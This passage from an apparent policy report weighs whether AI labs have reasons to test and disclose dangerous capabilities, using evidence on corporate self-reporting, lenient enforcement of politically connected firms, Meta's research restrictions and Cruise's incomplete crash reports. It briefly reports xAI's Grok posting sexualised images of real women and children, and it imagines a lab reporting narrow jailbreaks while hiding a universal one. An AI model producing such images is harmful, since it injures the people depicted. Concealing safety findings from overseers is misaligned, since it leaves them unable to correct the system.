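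A similar problem arises when a company monitors its own staff. Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them itself. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that this can discourage internal policing. Suppose employees would commit ten offences, each with a 0.2 chance of detection and a penalty of 100 for the company. The company expects to pay 10 × 0.2 × 100 = 200. A monitoring programme halves the offences but leaves records that raise the chance of detection to 0.6. The company now expects to pay 5 × 0.6 × 100 = 300, so monitoring raises its expected penalty even though it prevents five offences. An AI lab that logs everything its agents do is in much the same position if it is liable for their break-ins.

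Arlen proposes keeping the penalty high but reducing it substantially for companies that police themselves, report violations and cooperate. Federal sentencing guidelines have offered such reductions since 1991. In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Arlen (2012) argues that the reductions are too small, especially for large firms whose managers took part in the crime. She notes that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which is indirect evidence but consistent with her claim that the guidelines did little to improve detection and reporting.

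A company can also run the test and avoid writing down what it found. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the 1981 California decision about the Ford Pinto, as a precedent for companies losing in court over risks they had discussed internally. The paper argues that developers of dangerous technology have an incentive to suppress records unless the law requires them. An unwritten finding is harder to act on, because the engineers who build the next model may never hear of it.

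### Meta after the 2021 leaks

The best-documented recent example comes from social media. In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave Congress internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers' mental health. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021, as the controversy grew, Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop research on mental health harms. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* describes an email in which he remarked that Apple did not seem to study such things. That is close to the reasoning in the worked example, since Meta was in trouble after studying the harms, while Apple apparently had not studied them and faced no such trouble.

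The documents show Zuckerberg raising the question, and research did continue. But Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that it had changed. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said that researchers on sensitive subjects had to get lawyers' approval at every stage. He said that after his surveys found that 44% of virtual reality users had experienced harm in the previous three weeks, Meta removed questions about psychological harm because the answers were too "risky" to know. He also said that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them, and ordered him to erase evidence that children in Germany had faced demands for sex acts.

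Other testimony supports this. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal describes a company protocol that restricted research on suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking. Senator Chuck Grassley said Meta's lawyers reportedly told Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, to make sure her work did not put the company "at risk".

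Meta disputes this. A spokesperson said in September 2025 that critics had stitched a few examples into a false narrative, and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can approve many studies and still remove the most damaging questions. Sattizahn is not a neutral witness. Grassley said that Meta fired him six months after he raised concerns about its compliance with children's privacy law. That may have given him a grievance, but it would also give his colleagues a reason to keep quiet.

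Avoiding evidence did not work especially well. The email about Apple came out in litigation, and prosecutors in New Mexico played executives' recorded depositions at a trial of Meta (Lee, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri’s words used against them in never-before-seen videos*).

The case suggests that an AI lab under pressure might drop particular questions, leave results with a contractor or have lawyers soften the write-up, rather than stop testing. All of these are hard to see from outside. But Meta's trouble began with a leak and came from the press, Congress and the courts, so the case provides little evidence about how a company responds when officials punish it for a voluntary report, and none about favouritism. AI labs also need many of their test results to build a model at all, whereas Meta could build a popular headset without knowing how many users felt distressed by it.

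### Why labs test anyway

In the worked example, testing leaves the lab 2 worse off than not testing, so the lab will test if the engineering benefit exceeds 2. That benefit is probably large for hacking tests, because a lab selling a programming assistant wants to know how well the model finds flaws in code. A lab has a less obvious engineering reason to measure how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Fear of penalties is therefore more likely to reduce testing for biological dangers than for hacking.

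Outsiders also test models, which makes it riskier for a lab not to test its own. If government evaluators, customers and rivals raise the chance of discovery from 0.3 to above 0.4, the lab in the example is better off testing its model itself. Labs that publish system cards also put pressure on one another to test, because readers may suspect a bad result when a lab leaves out a test its competitors report.

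Insurers could add to this pressure. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) urge them to require evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to use the scores in setting premiums. A bad score would raise the premium, so an insurer that wants honest tests has to charge even more when there is no score.

The law can require a test. When Casper and colleagues compared countries in February 2025, the European Union and South Korea had laws requiring developers to assess risks internally, while the United States and Britain did not. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could control testing perfectly, it could demand disclosure without losing any information. Real testing rules are much cruder. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider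 but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. A rule for AI labs would have the same weakness if it covered hacking but not biology. Labs would also still have to decide for themselves whether to look for dangers nobody had thought to include.

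## Evidence that well-connected companies get lighter enforcement

The worked examples assumed that officials would forgive a favoured lab 80% of its penalty. Nobody has measured how much leniency well-connected AI labs get, but economists have measured it for power stations, banks, factories and mines. They usually find some leniency, though often far less than 80%. Some officials inspect well-connected companies less, while others inspect them as usual but impose smaller fines.

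### Companies that spend on politics

*Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer 2005) compared inspections at 63 privately operated American nuclear plants with their parent companies' political spending. Large donors complied less with the rules than small ones, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored them less. Gordon and Hafer argue that heavy political spending shows officials a company is willing to fight their decisions, so officials leave it alone. By the same logic, a rich AI lab that spends heavily on politics might get gentle treatment even from an administration that dislikes it. The sample is small, though, and the companies chose how much to spend, so other differences between them could explain the result.

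Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, shows a similar pattern. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) finds that companies with long-term connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and paid lower penalties when they did. Donations to politicians with influence over the SEC had the largest effect. According to the International Business Times, Correia studied companies that corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006, and found that an extra $1 million in donations over five years was associated with half the probability of prosecution.

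Individual executives also seem to benefit from political connections. *Negation of Sanctions* finds that, among executives accused of fraud, each extra $10,000 in yearly political donations was associated with a 53-day shorter ban from senior posts. The average executive in the sample earned $3.2 million a year, so 53 days of pay came to about $458,000.

Banks that lobby also seem to get lighter treatment. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019), which used data on all US commercial and savings banks, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Each additional year of lobbying experience cut the probability by a further 11.4%. Lambert counted only severe formal actions by the three federal bank supervisors around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, according to his Cato Institute summary of the same title.

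### Better treated, or better behaved?

Politically connected companies differ from other companies in many ways. They may get fewer penalties because they have better lawyers and more careful managers, and so deserve fewer.

Causation can also run in the other direction, from a company's problems to its political spending. Gordon and Hafer found some support for their prediction that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending. If that is right, troubled companies will have small donations and large penalties, and a researcher will find that larger donors receive lighter penalties even if officials ignore donations.

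Correia's study only partly rules out the possibility that connected companies face less enforcement because they did less wrong. Every company in the sample had accounts that needed correcting, but some corrections follow fraud and others follow honest mistakes, and connected companies may have made more of the honest kind. Lambert's result held when he used instrumental variables, factors that make a bank more likely to lobby but should not otherwise affect how regulators treat it. He also found that lobbying banks had a 12% higher risk of default and almost 50% lower returns on their assets, which suggests that regulators were not treating them more lightly because they were better run.

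Lambert concedes that another explanation is hard to rule out. A bank that lobbies also gives its supervisors information, and supervisors who understand a problem may see no need for a formal order. Similarly, an AI lab whose engineers speak to government testers every week might avoid formal action because officials know it is already fixing the problem.

Officials might also be trying to please voters instead of donors. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) points out that politicians may steer an agency towards what voters want, whether or not a company has connections. A large employer could then get lenient treatment without making political donations.

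Some well-connected companies even receive more scrutiny. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied comment letters, in which SEC staff question a company about its filings. They found that the SEC was more likely to review politically connected companies in this way, and that it examined more issues and assigned more senior staff when it did. They consider this inconsistent with the idea that companies have captured the SEC. But it doesn't contradict Correia's finding, since an agency can ask a company more questions and still punish it less. Early questions may also lead a company to fix problems that would otherwise have ended in enforcement.

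### Close elections and lost friends

Close elections distribute political connections among companies almost at random, so researchers can use them to test whether connections lead to lighter enforcement. Suppose two companies each donate to a candidate in a close race, and the first company's candidate wins by a point while the second's loses by a point. Both companies chose to donate, and neither could have known the result. If officials later treat the first company more leniently, the most likely reason is its connection to a member of Congress.

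*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) applied this method to the Clean Air Act, using data on 4,805 company-years from 1980 to 2010. It used congressional races won by less than five percentage points, compared with an average margin of about 34 points. Winners of these close races had received about half of the companies' contributions, however narrow the margin, which suggests that donors could not predict who would win.

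A company's connections are measured by the share of the candidates it backed in close races who won. A typical difference in that share is about a third, or roughly three more winners for a company that backed nine candidates. Companies with that advantage paid about 4.4% less in total penalties the next year, yet the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated them just as often. Air monitors within two miles of their plants showed no clear difference in pollution, apart from weak signs of more carbon monoxide near the connected companies' plants. So the EPA punished the connected companies less even though they were apparently no cleaner.

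The effect reversed when a politician whom a company had supported lost office. The company's penalties rose by about 1.9%, while the number of investigations again did not change. If connected companies had received lower penalties only because they behaved better, their penalties should not have risen just after the politician lost.

Special elections caused by a death or resignation provide another test, because companies did not plan for them. Only 27 were close, but in those, companies that had backed only the winner again received lower penalties than companies that had backed only the loser. The difference was about 59%, using the same conversion that gives 4.4% in the main analysis. Even a company that went from having no winning candidates to having only winners would have paid 13% less in the main analysis. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its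 size.

The comparison group is companies that backed the losing candidate, and the winner may hold a grudge against them. The gap in penalties could therefore come from leniency toward supporters, hostility toward opponents or both, and the difference matters for AI labs.

### Swing states

Officials can also favour companies because of where they operate. American presidential elections depend on a few battleground states that either party could win, so presidents have a reason not to annoy employers there. *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation* (Gulen and Myers, 2018) compared 11,398 facilities on either side of borders between battleground and other states, using Clean Water Act records from 1976 to 2014. Regulators found violations at 10.9% of the battleground facilities per year, against 22.8% of the facilities across the border. The difference shrank to 5.9 percentage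 points when the same facilities were followed as their states gained or lost battleground status.

A low violation rate can mean that officials overlooked violations or that facilities polluted less. Gulen and Myers argue that officials overlooked violations, since there is no obvious reason why a close presidential race would make a state's factories cleaner. The lower rates in battleground states came almost entirely from states that ran the permit programme themselves under EPA supervision, and barely appeared where the EPA ran it directly. But the published version, *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (Gulen and Myers, 2024), also reports that battleground facilities had looser limits in their permits, so some were legally discharging amounts that would have been violations in a neighbouring state. The equivalent for AI would be a definition that exempts more models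 from review, leaving no violation for officials to overlook.

### When leniency does harm

Lighter enforcement does little damage if the rules are pointless, so it matters whether connected companies hurt more people. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, counted 1,332 worker deaths at listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and similar industries between 2008 and 2013. They classed a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or a more senior official. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others. The rate was still two to three times as high after adjusting for size, industry, province and other differences. Within the same company, the death rate also rose when connected executives arrived and fell when they left.

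Connections seemed to protect companies only in years when nobody died. Among companies that were connected in some years but not others, newspapers reported major safety violations in 0% of connected years without a death and 4.6% of unconnected ones, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.11). In years with a death, the rates were almost identical, at 16% and 15.8%. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies also lost about 8% more of their value than unconnected ones, perhaps because investors expected the protection to end.

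Some provinces stopped promoting officials who missed safety targets. Death rates then fell, mainly at connected companies. Pollution fines at those companies also fell, possibly because they had begun to use their influence to avoid environmental rules instead of safety rules.

The main weakness of this evidence is that companies choose their executives. A company that plans to cut corners on safety may hire a former mayor for that reason, and the executive's arrival would then coincide with the deaths without causing them. Hidden deaths are less of a concern, because connected companies are probably better at concealing accidents, which would make the true gap larger than the reported one.

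### What each study measured

| Study | Scrutiny | Findings and penalties | Conduct or harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Hafer | Less monitoring of large donors | Not the main measure | Large donors comply less | Few plants; spending is a choice |
| Correia | Not the main measure | Fewer enforcement actions, lower penalties | All had corrected their accounts | Corrections differ in seriousness |
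| Heese and colleagues | More reviews | Not the main measure | Not the main measure | Early review may replace punishment |
| Lambert | Not the main measure | 44.7% lower chance of severe action | Riskier, less profitable banks | Lobbying also informs regulators |
| Heitz and colleagues | No difference | About 4.4% lower | No clear difference in pollution | Size uncertain; data end in 2010 |
| Gulen and Myers | Not measured directly | 5.9 to 11.9 points fewer violations | Inferred to be similar | Measures a state's importance, not a company's |
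| Fisman and Wang | Possibly fewer reported violations before a death | No difference after a death | Two to three times the death rate | Companies choose their executives |

On the ordinary terms used earlier, silence costs a lab 30 and a report costs 20, so leniency would have to cut the expected penalty by more than a third to make silence cheaper. The 4.4% reduction that Heitz and colleagues found would lower the cost of silence only to 28.7, and the lab would still report. A reduction as large as the one Lambert found among banks would lower it to 16.6, and the lab would stay silent. Leniency of the size found in other industries could therefore change a lab's decision to report or leave it the same.

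That calculation applies only if officials are lenient to a favoured lab when they catch it but not when it reports itself. The main results of these studies do not separate connected companies that confessed from those that officials caught, so they show that favour can benefit a company but not whether it discourages disclosure.

### What can be compared among AI companies

Political spending by AI companies and their leaders involves much larger sums than the donations Heitz and colleagues studied, which were capped at $10,000 per company for each candidate in an election cycle. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee that supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public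 First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These figures are hard to analyze with the existing methods. Some of the money comes from founders and executives instead of companies. Much of it goes to super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited amounts and do not give directly to candidates. Heitz and colleagues ended their data in 2010 because after that they could not reliably trace money from super PAC donors to particular politicians.

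Donations also don't reliably show which companies are in favour at a given moment. Musk and Trump quarrelled publicly in June 2025, and Trump threatened the government contracts of Musk's companies. The next month the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anyone who used donations to predict contracts would have expected xAI to do better than the others before the quarrel and worse after it. The equal ceilings fit neither prediction, but they don't show how much each company went on to earn, and they predate the dispute that shut Anthropic out.

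Lobbying is no easier to use. Lambert could compare banks that lobbied with banks that did not, but all the leading American labs lobby. Six labs observed for four years also provide only 24 company-years, about half a percent as many as Heitz and colleagues had, and two labs have rarely done the same thing at the same time.

No study has yet measured whether a well-connected AI lab gets a lighter response than another lab for the same conduct, or whether official favour changes how often labs test for dangers or how much they disclose. A useful first step would be a public record of each incident, showing how officials learned of it, how severe it was and what they did about it.

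### The response to Grok's sexualised images

At least one case allows a comparison of how different authorities treated the same conduct by the same company. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of Musk's social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of them publicly, so authorities around the world saw the behaviour at the same time, and none of them needed xAI to report it.

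Several authorities acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on January 14 and soon ordered the company to stop. The European Commission followed on January 26, and French investigators searched X's Paris offices on February 3.

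U.S. federal officials announced no comparable action against xAI in those weeks. The Justice Department said it would prosecute people who produced or possessed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, a warning more to users than to the company. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's networks.

This is consistent with favouritism, but differences in the law could also explain it. Britain and the European Union already had statutes that make large platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content. The closest American equivalent, the Take It Down Act of 2025, gave platforms until May 19, 2026 to set up a system for removing intimate images shared without consent, so federal officials could not yet enforce that duty in January. They still had general powers over unfair business practices, so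 the gap in the law explains only part of their restraint.

Foreign officials may not have been neutral either. The European Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, and American officials had attacked that fine as hostile to American companies. Comparing American and European enforcement cannot show whether American regulators were too lenient or European regulators were too strict.

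California is a better comparison because it deals with the same company under the same federal constitution, but its attorney general is a Democrat who enforces state laws. These events also all come from the first weeks of the affair, when authorities were opening cases, not yet deciding them. Federal agencies often investigate in private, too. Showing favouritism would require a record of how the same federal officials responded when a model from a lab with poor relations in Washington did the same thing on the same scale.

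## Evidence on what happens to companies that report themselves

Some studies of polluters, price-fixing cartels and companies with false accounts look directly at self-reporting, which the research on well-connected companies does not. Some of the companies that reported themselves escaped punishment, while others were more likely to be punished than if they had cooperated less.

### Polluters who confess to the EPA

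Since December 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for polluters that report their own violations. A plant can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine if it finds the violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days, fixes it (usually within 60 days) and cooperates. If it found the violation by chance, it can avoid 75% of that part. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists nine conditions. The policy excludes violations reported after officials have announced an inspection, violations that caused serious harm, and violations repeated within three years. The plant must also pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. For example, a plant that skipped several months of waste sampling owes the cost of that sampling, so it cannot profit by breaking the rule and then reporting itself.

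Few facilities take up the offer. In 2001, 1,158 disclosed a violation, about one in a thousand of those the EPA regulates. In a later paper than the one on Coors, Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 and found that more than 90% of the violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. One reason may be that the policy forgives only the punitive part of a fine, so it offers little to a company that saved a lot of money by not installing pollution controls.

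Pressure from officials seems to encourage companies to report themselves. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to do so if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them in a campaign. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a letter from one such campaign, which invited small steel mills to report themselves "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills". Stafford also found that plants with more inspections in the previous five years were more likely to disclose. Other research on the same policy, however, found no sign that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use.

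Stafford mainly asked whether confessing led to fewer inspections later. Her data covered about 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001, and she looked at which facilities officials inspected in 2002. Because facilities that confess differ from those that don't, she used state immunity laws as an instrumental variable. These laws protect companies that confess from civil penalties, which encourages confession but should not affect which facilities inspectors visit.

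For a typical plant, disclosing a violation cut the chance of an inspection the next year from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a typical plant with a poor record, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%. The average reduction across all the plants was about four fifths. These effects are very large, but the estimates come from only 325 disclosures and depend on the assumption about state laws, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

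In Stafford's data, a typical plant was roughly twice as likely to disclose violations if its state had an immunity law. Laws that only kept audit findings out of court made no clear difference. Stafford suggests that such laws make it safer for a company to look for violations but give it no direct reason to report them.

Inspecting companies less often after they report themselves makes sense if they then behave better. Toffel and Short (2008), in the working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this among facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had reported themselves with more than 19,000 that had not but were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. After reporting themselves, facilities had 17% fewer inspections than the matched facilities. They also had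 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, which is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7.

These gains came from facilities with clean records, which had 23% fewer inspections and 23% fewer releases. Facilities with recent violations showed no clear change in either. This seems to conflict with Stafford's finding that plants with poor records gained the most from reporting themselves. The studies cover different laws and years, and Toffel and Short followed facilities for longer, but neither study explains the disagreement. The disagreement matters to a lab in disfavour because its position resembles that of a plant with a poor record.

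*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that companies that reported their own violations also complied better with the law, and concludes that they deserved the lighter scrutiny. But self-reporting may not have caused the improvement, since a manager who has already decided to clean up may report violations as part of the same effort. And among 178 plants in the chemical industry, those that used the Audit Policy had much the same emissions trends afterwards as those that did not.

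The EPA never promised to inspect companies less if they reported themselves, and its staff disagreed about how to treat those companies. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that had reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to see a disclosure as a "red flag". Companies that reported themselves fared well on average, but a manager deciding whether to report could not know which inspector would read the disclosure.

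A large reward can also encourage companies to report minor problems as cover for serious ones. Stafford warns that a plant could confess to a paperwork error to get a year without inspections, then commit a worse violation during that year. Her data show that the reward is large enough to make this tempting, but not that any plant did it. A lab could similarly report several narrow jailbreaks promptly while keeping quiet about a universal one.

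### Companies that help the SEC

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Restatements are public, so the company has little choice about revealing that something went wrong, but it can choose how much to help the SEC find out why. In 2001 the SEC published the Seaboard Report, which listed the kinds of cooperation it would consider when deciding whether to punish a company, but did not commit to any particular reduction in penalties.

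Files (2012) tested in *SEC enforcement* whether companies benefited from cooperating. She counted a company as cooperative if it started an independent investigation into its own misconduct. Outside lawyers or forensic accountants usually ran the investigation and then gave their findings to the SEC. Cooperative companies were more likely to face a sanction, but paid smaller penalties.

The figures below come from earlier versions of the study. *Do More Transparent Corporate Actions Following a Restatement Influence the SEC's Decision* (Files, 2009) examined 1,249 restatements announced between 1997 and 2005. The SEC took action against the company, its managers or both in 119 cases. Starting an independent investigation raised the odds of a sanction by 344%. Putting the restatement in the headline of a press release, instead of further down, raised them by 68%. *The Impact of Cooperation*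 (2010), a post about a later draft on the securities-law blog SEC Actions, reports that companies that investigated themselves paid $37.4 million less on average.

Cooperation can make enforcement more likely and still reduce the penalty, because the SEC decides separately whether to pursue a company and how heavily to penalize it. Its staff cannot pursue every restatement, so they have reason to choose cases they can prove with little work. An internal investigation gives them witnesses, documents and a timeline, which makes that company an easier target. Once they have a case, they can reward the company's help with a smaller penalty. In the reporting condition, cooperation raised p and lowered f.

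A company gains from reporting itself only if the smaller penalty outweighs the higher chance of a sanction. Suppose its chance of a sanction would otherwise be 10%. Raising the odds by 344% brings that chance to about 33%, so the penalty would have to fall by about 70% for the company to break even. A sanction may also lead to managers losing their jobs and the share price falling, however small the penalty.

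Hidden differences between companies could also produce this pattern. Boards may be more likely to order an investigation when they suspect serious fraud, which would explain the extra sanctions but not the smaller penalties, since serious fraud should bring larger ones. The investigations may also have allowed the SEC to win milder cases that it would otherwise have dropped. Those cases would lower the average penalty among cooperative companies even if the SEC gave no discount. Files controls for the severity of the restatement, which reduces both problems but does not remove them.

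*SEC Enforcement* (Files, 2011) reports that companies that announced the problem sooner were both less likely to face a sanction and paid less. Unlike an investigator's report, an earlier announcement does not give the SEC a ready-made case.

In 2010, the SEC added formal cooperation policies to its enforcement manual. Leone, Li and Liu (2020), in *On the SEC’s 2010 Enforcement Cooperation Program*, compared the years before and after. They scored each company on four actions: investigating itself, reporting promptly, disclosing prominently and replacing executives. From 2002 to 2010, each extra point raised the probability of enforcement by 4.2% and the penalty by $2.04 million. From 2011 to 2014, each extra point lowered the probability by 4.6% and the penalty by $2.55 million.

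Their findings for the earlier period are bleaker than Files's, because cooperative companies paid more as well as facing more sanctions. The studies cover different years and measure cooperation differently, so they may both be right. The evidence for a change after 2010 also comes from a comparison over time with no control group, so other changes at the SEC, which the financial crisis had embarrassed, could have affected the results. Still, the direction of the change fits the simplest explanation, that companies began to benefit from cooperating once officials had committed in writing to rewarding it.

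Leone and colleagues find some evidence that, under the new terms, companies replaced executives more often and started fewer independent investigations after 2010. By then the SEC rewarded companies for replacing executives, but it still penalised those that investigated themselves and did not share the findings. Clearer rules may therefore have led some companies to investigate themselves less.

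The SEC did not always explain what companies had done to earn leniency. In July 2010 it settled an accounting fraud case with Sunrise Senior Living, which ran homes for the elderly. It imposed no penalty on the company and credited its "substantial assistance" but, as SEC Actions points out, did not say what that assistance was. Other companies could learn that assisting the SEC had helped Sunrise, but not what kind of assistance to offer. According to Leone and colleagues, the SEC described companies' cooperation in more detail after 2010.

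### Immunity for the first cartel member to confess

Companies that secretly agree on prices commit a crime, and their managers can go to prison. Since 1978, the US Justice Department had offered leniency to cartel members who confessed, but prosecutors could still refuse it, and only about one company a year applied. In August 1993, the department made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, if it met published conditions. Its executives and employees would also escape prosecution if they cooperated. A company could still qualify after an investigation had started, but this was less certain. Within a few years, applications rose to more than one a month.

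More applications do not prove that the policy worked, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) instead tests the policy by tracking how many cartels are discovered over time. If the policy helps officials detect existing cartels, discoveries should jump at once. If it also discourages companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller examined the department's cartel prosecutions over about twenty years from 1985 and found both the jump and the later fall. His estimates imply that the detection rate rose by roughly 60% and that the rate at which new cartels formed fell by a similar proportion.

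The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on the date of the change, so anything else that altered cartel enforcement in the mid-1990s could have contributed to the results. The department also changed several terms at once, so Miller's results cannot separate the effect of guaranteeing a reward from the effect of protecting employees or allowing late confessions.

Cartel members also have a reason to confess quickly, because each holds evidence against the others and only the first to confess gets full immunity. Labs do not usually hold such evidence about one another. The closest equivalent is evidence of a weakness that several labs' models share.

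In 2003 the Justice Department gave conditional immunity to Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company. The department withdrew it the next year, saying that the company had not stopped colluding promptly after discovering the offence, and later indicted the company. Stolt-Nielsen could defend itself because it had a signed agreement that a court could review, and in 2007 a federal judge dismissed the indictment, ruling that the company had kept its side of the agreement.

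### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The programme is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

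A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a form describing what happened, with a name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts read the report for urgent hazards and, if they find one, alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter. They may call the reporter to clarify something. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, keeping no record of who sent the report. Before adding the report to a public database, the analysts also remove or generalize dates, company names and other details that could identify the people involved.

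This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department. Both kinds of report keep the reporter's name.

For everything else, a federal rule bars the FAA from using the report to punish the reporter. The FAA may still learn of the same violation in another way, such as from radar records, and can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot can show that he or she sent the report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident or revealed a lack of competence, and must be the first the FAA has found against the pilot in five years.

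Aviation workers filed about 100,000 reports a year in the late 2010s. This shows that they trust the system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. As Toffel and Short note, federal auditors found in 2004 that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for evaluating the system's overall effectiveness. The waiver protects individuals, while airlines that want to disclose their own violations deal directly with the FAA under a separate programme.

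### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a company reports an incident but leaves out the worst part. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but the connection was poor, and they did not say aloud that the car had dragged her. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first heard about the dragging from another government agency.

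On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal vehicle-safety agency. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

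Cruise's fines of about $2.1 million mattered far less than the loss of its permits. Concealment was likely to fail in this case, because the car had recorded the event and the injured woman and the rescuers knew what had happened. The effects of the concealment are hard to separate from those of the crash. The Department of Motor Vehicles said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had given a full account. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive regulators.

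### What differs between these settings

| Setting | Who receives the report | Certainty of the reward | Threat to those who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | The agency that inspects and fines | Written for fines, unstated for inspections | Low for most plants, higher for those the EPA targets |
| SEC before 2010 | The agency that punishes | Left to officials | High, since the restatement is public |
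| SEC after 2010 | The agency that punishes | Written policies, with discretion left | High, for the same reason |
| Cartels after 1993 | The prosecutor | Automatic for the first, on published conditions | Another member may confess first |
| Aviation reports | NASA, which cannot punish | Written, with exclusions | The FAA may learn of the violation elsewhere |

The SEC and cartel programmes are the best evidence that companies respond to certainty about how they will be treated, because in each case the same agency dealt with the same kind of offence before and after it clarified its terms. Aviation suggests that it also matters who receives the report, although the cartel programme shows that companies will confess even to a prosecutor if the promise of leniency is firm and the alternative is bad enough. A lab reporting to Washington in December 2026 has no firm promise of leniency, and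 whoever receives its report has the power to punish it.

The threat of inspection is harder to judge. It seems to prompt polluters to confess, but the same officials usually control both the threat and the reward for confessing. A company that sees inspectors as hostile may doubt that they will honour a discount. The average figures in Stafford and in Toffel and Short do not capture this problem.

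A lab that reports a dangerous capability benefits less from forgiveness than a company that reports a violation, because the lab usually hasn't committed an offence. The EPA loses little by waiving a fine for a past violation that the plant has already fixed. If a lab reports that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger may remain after the report, and officials may have to restrict the model even if they forgive the lab.

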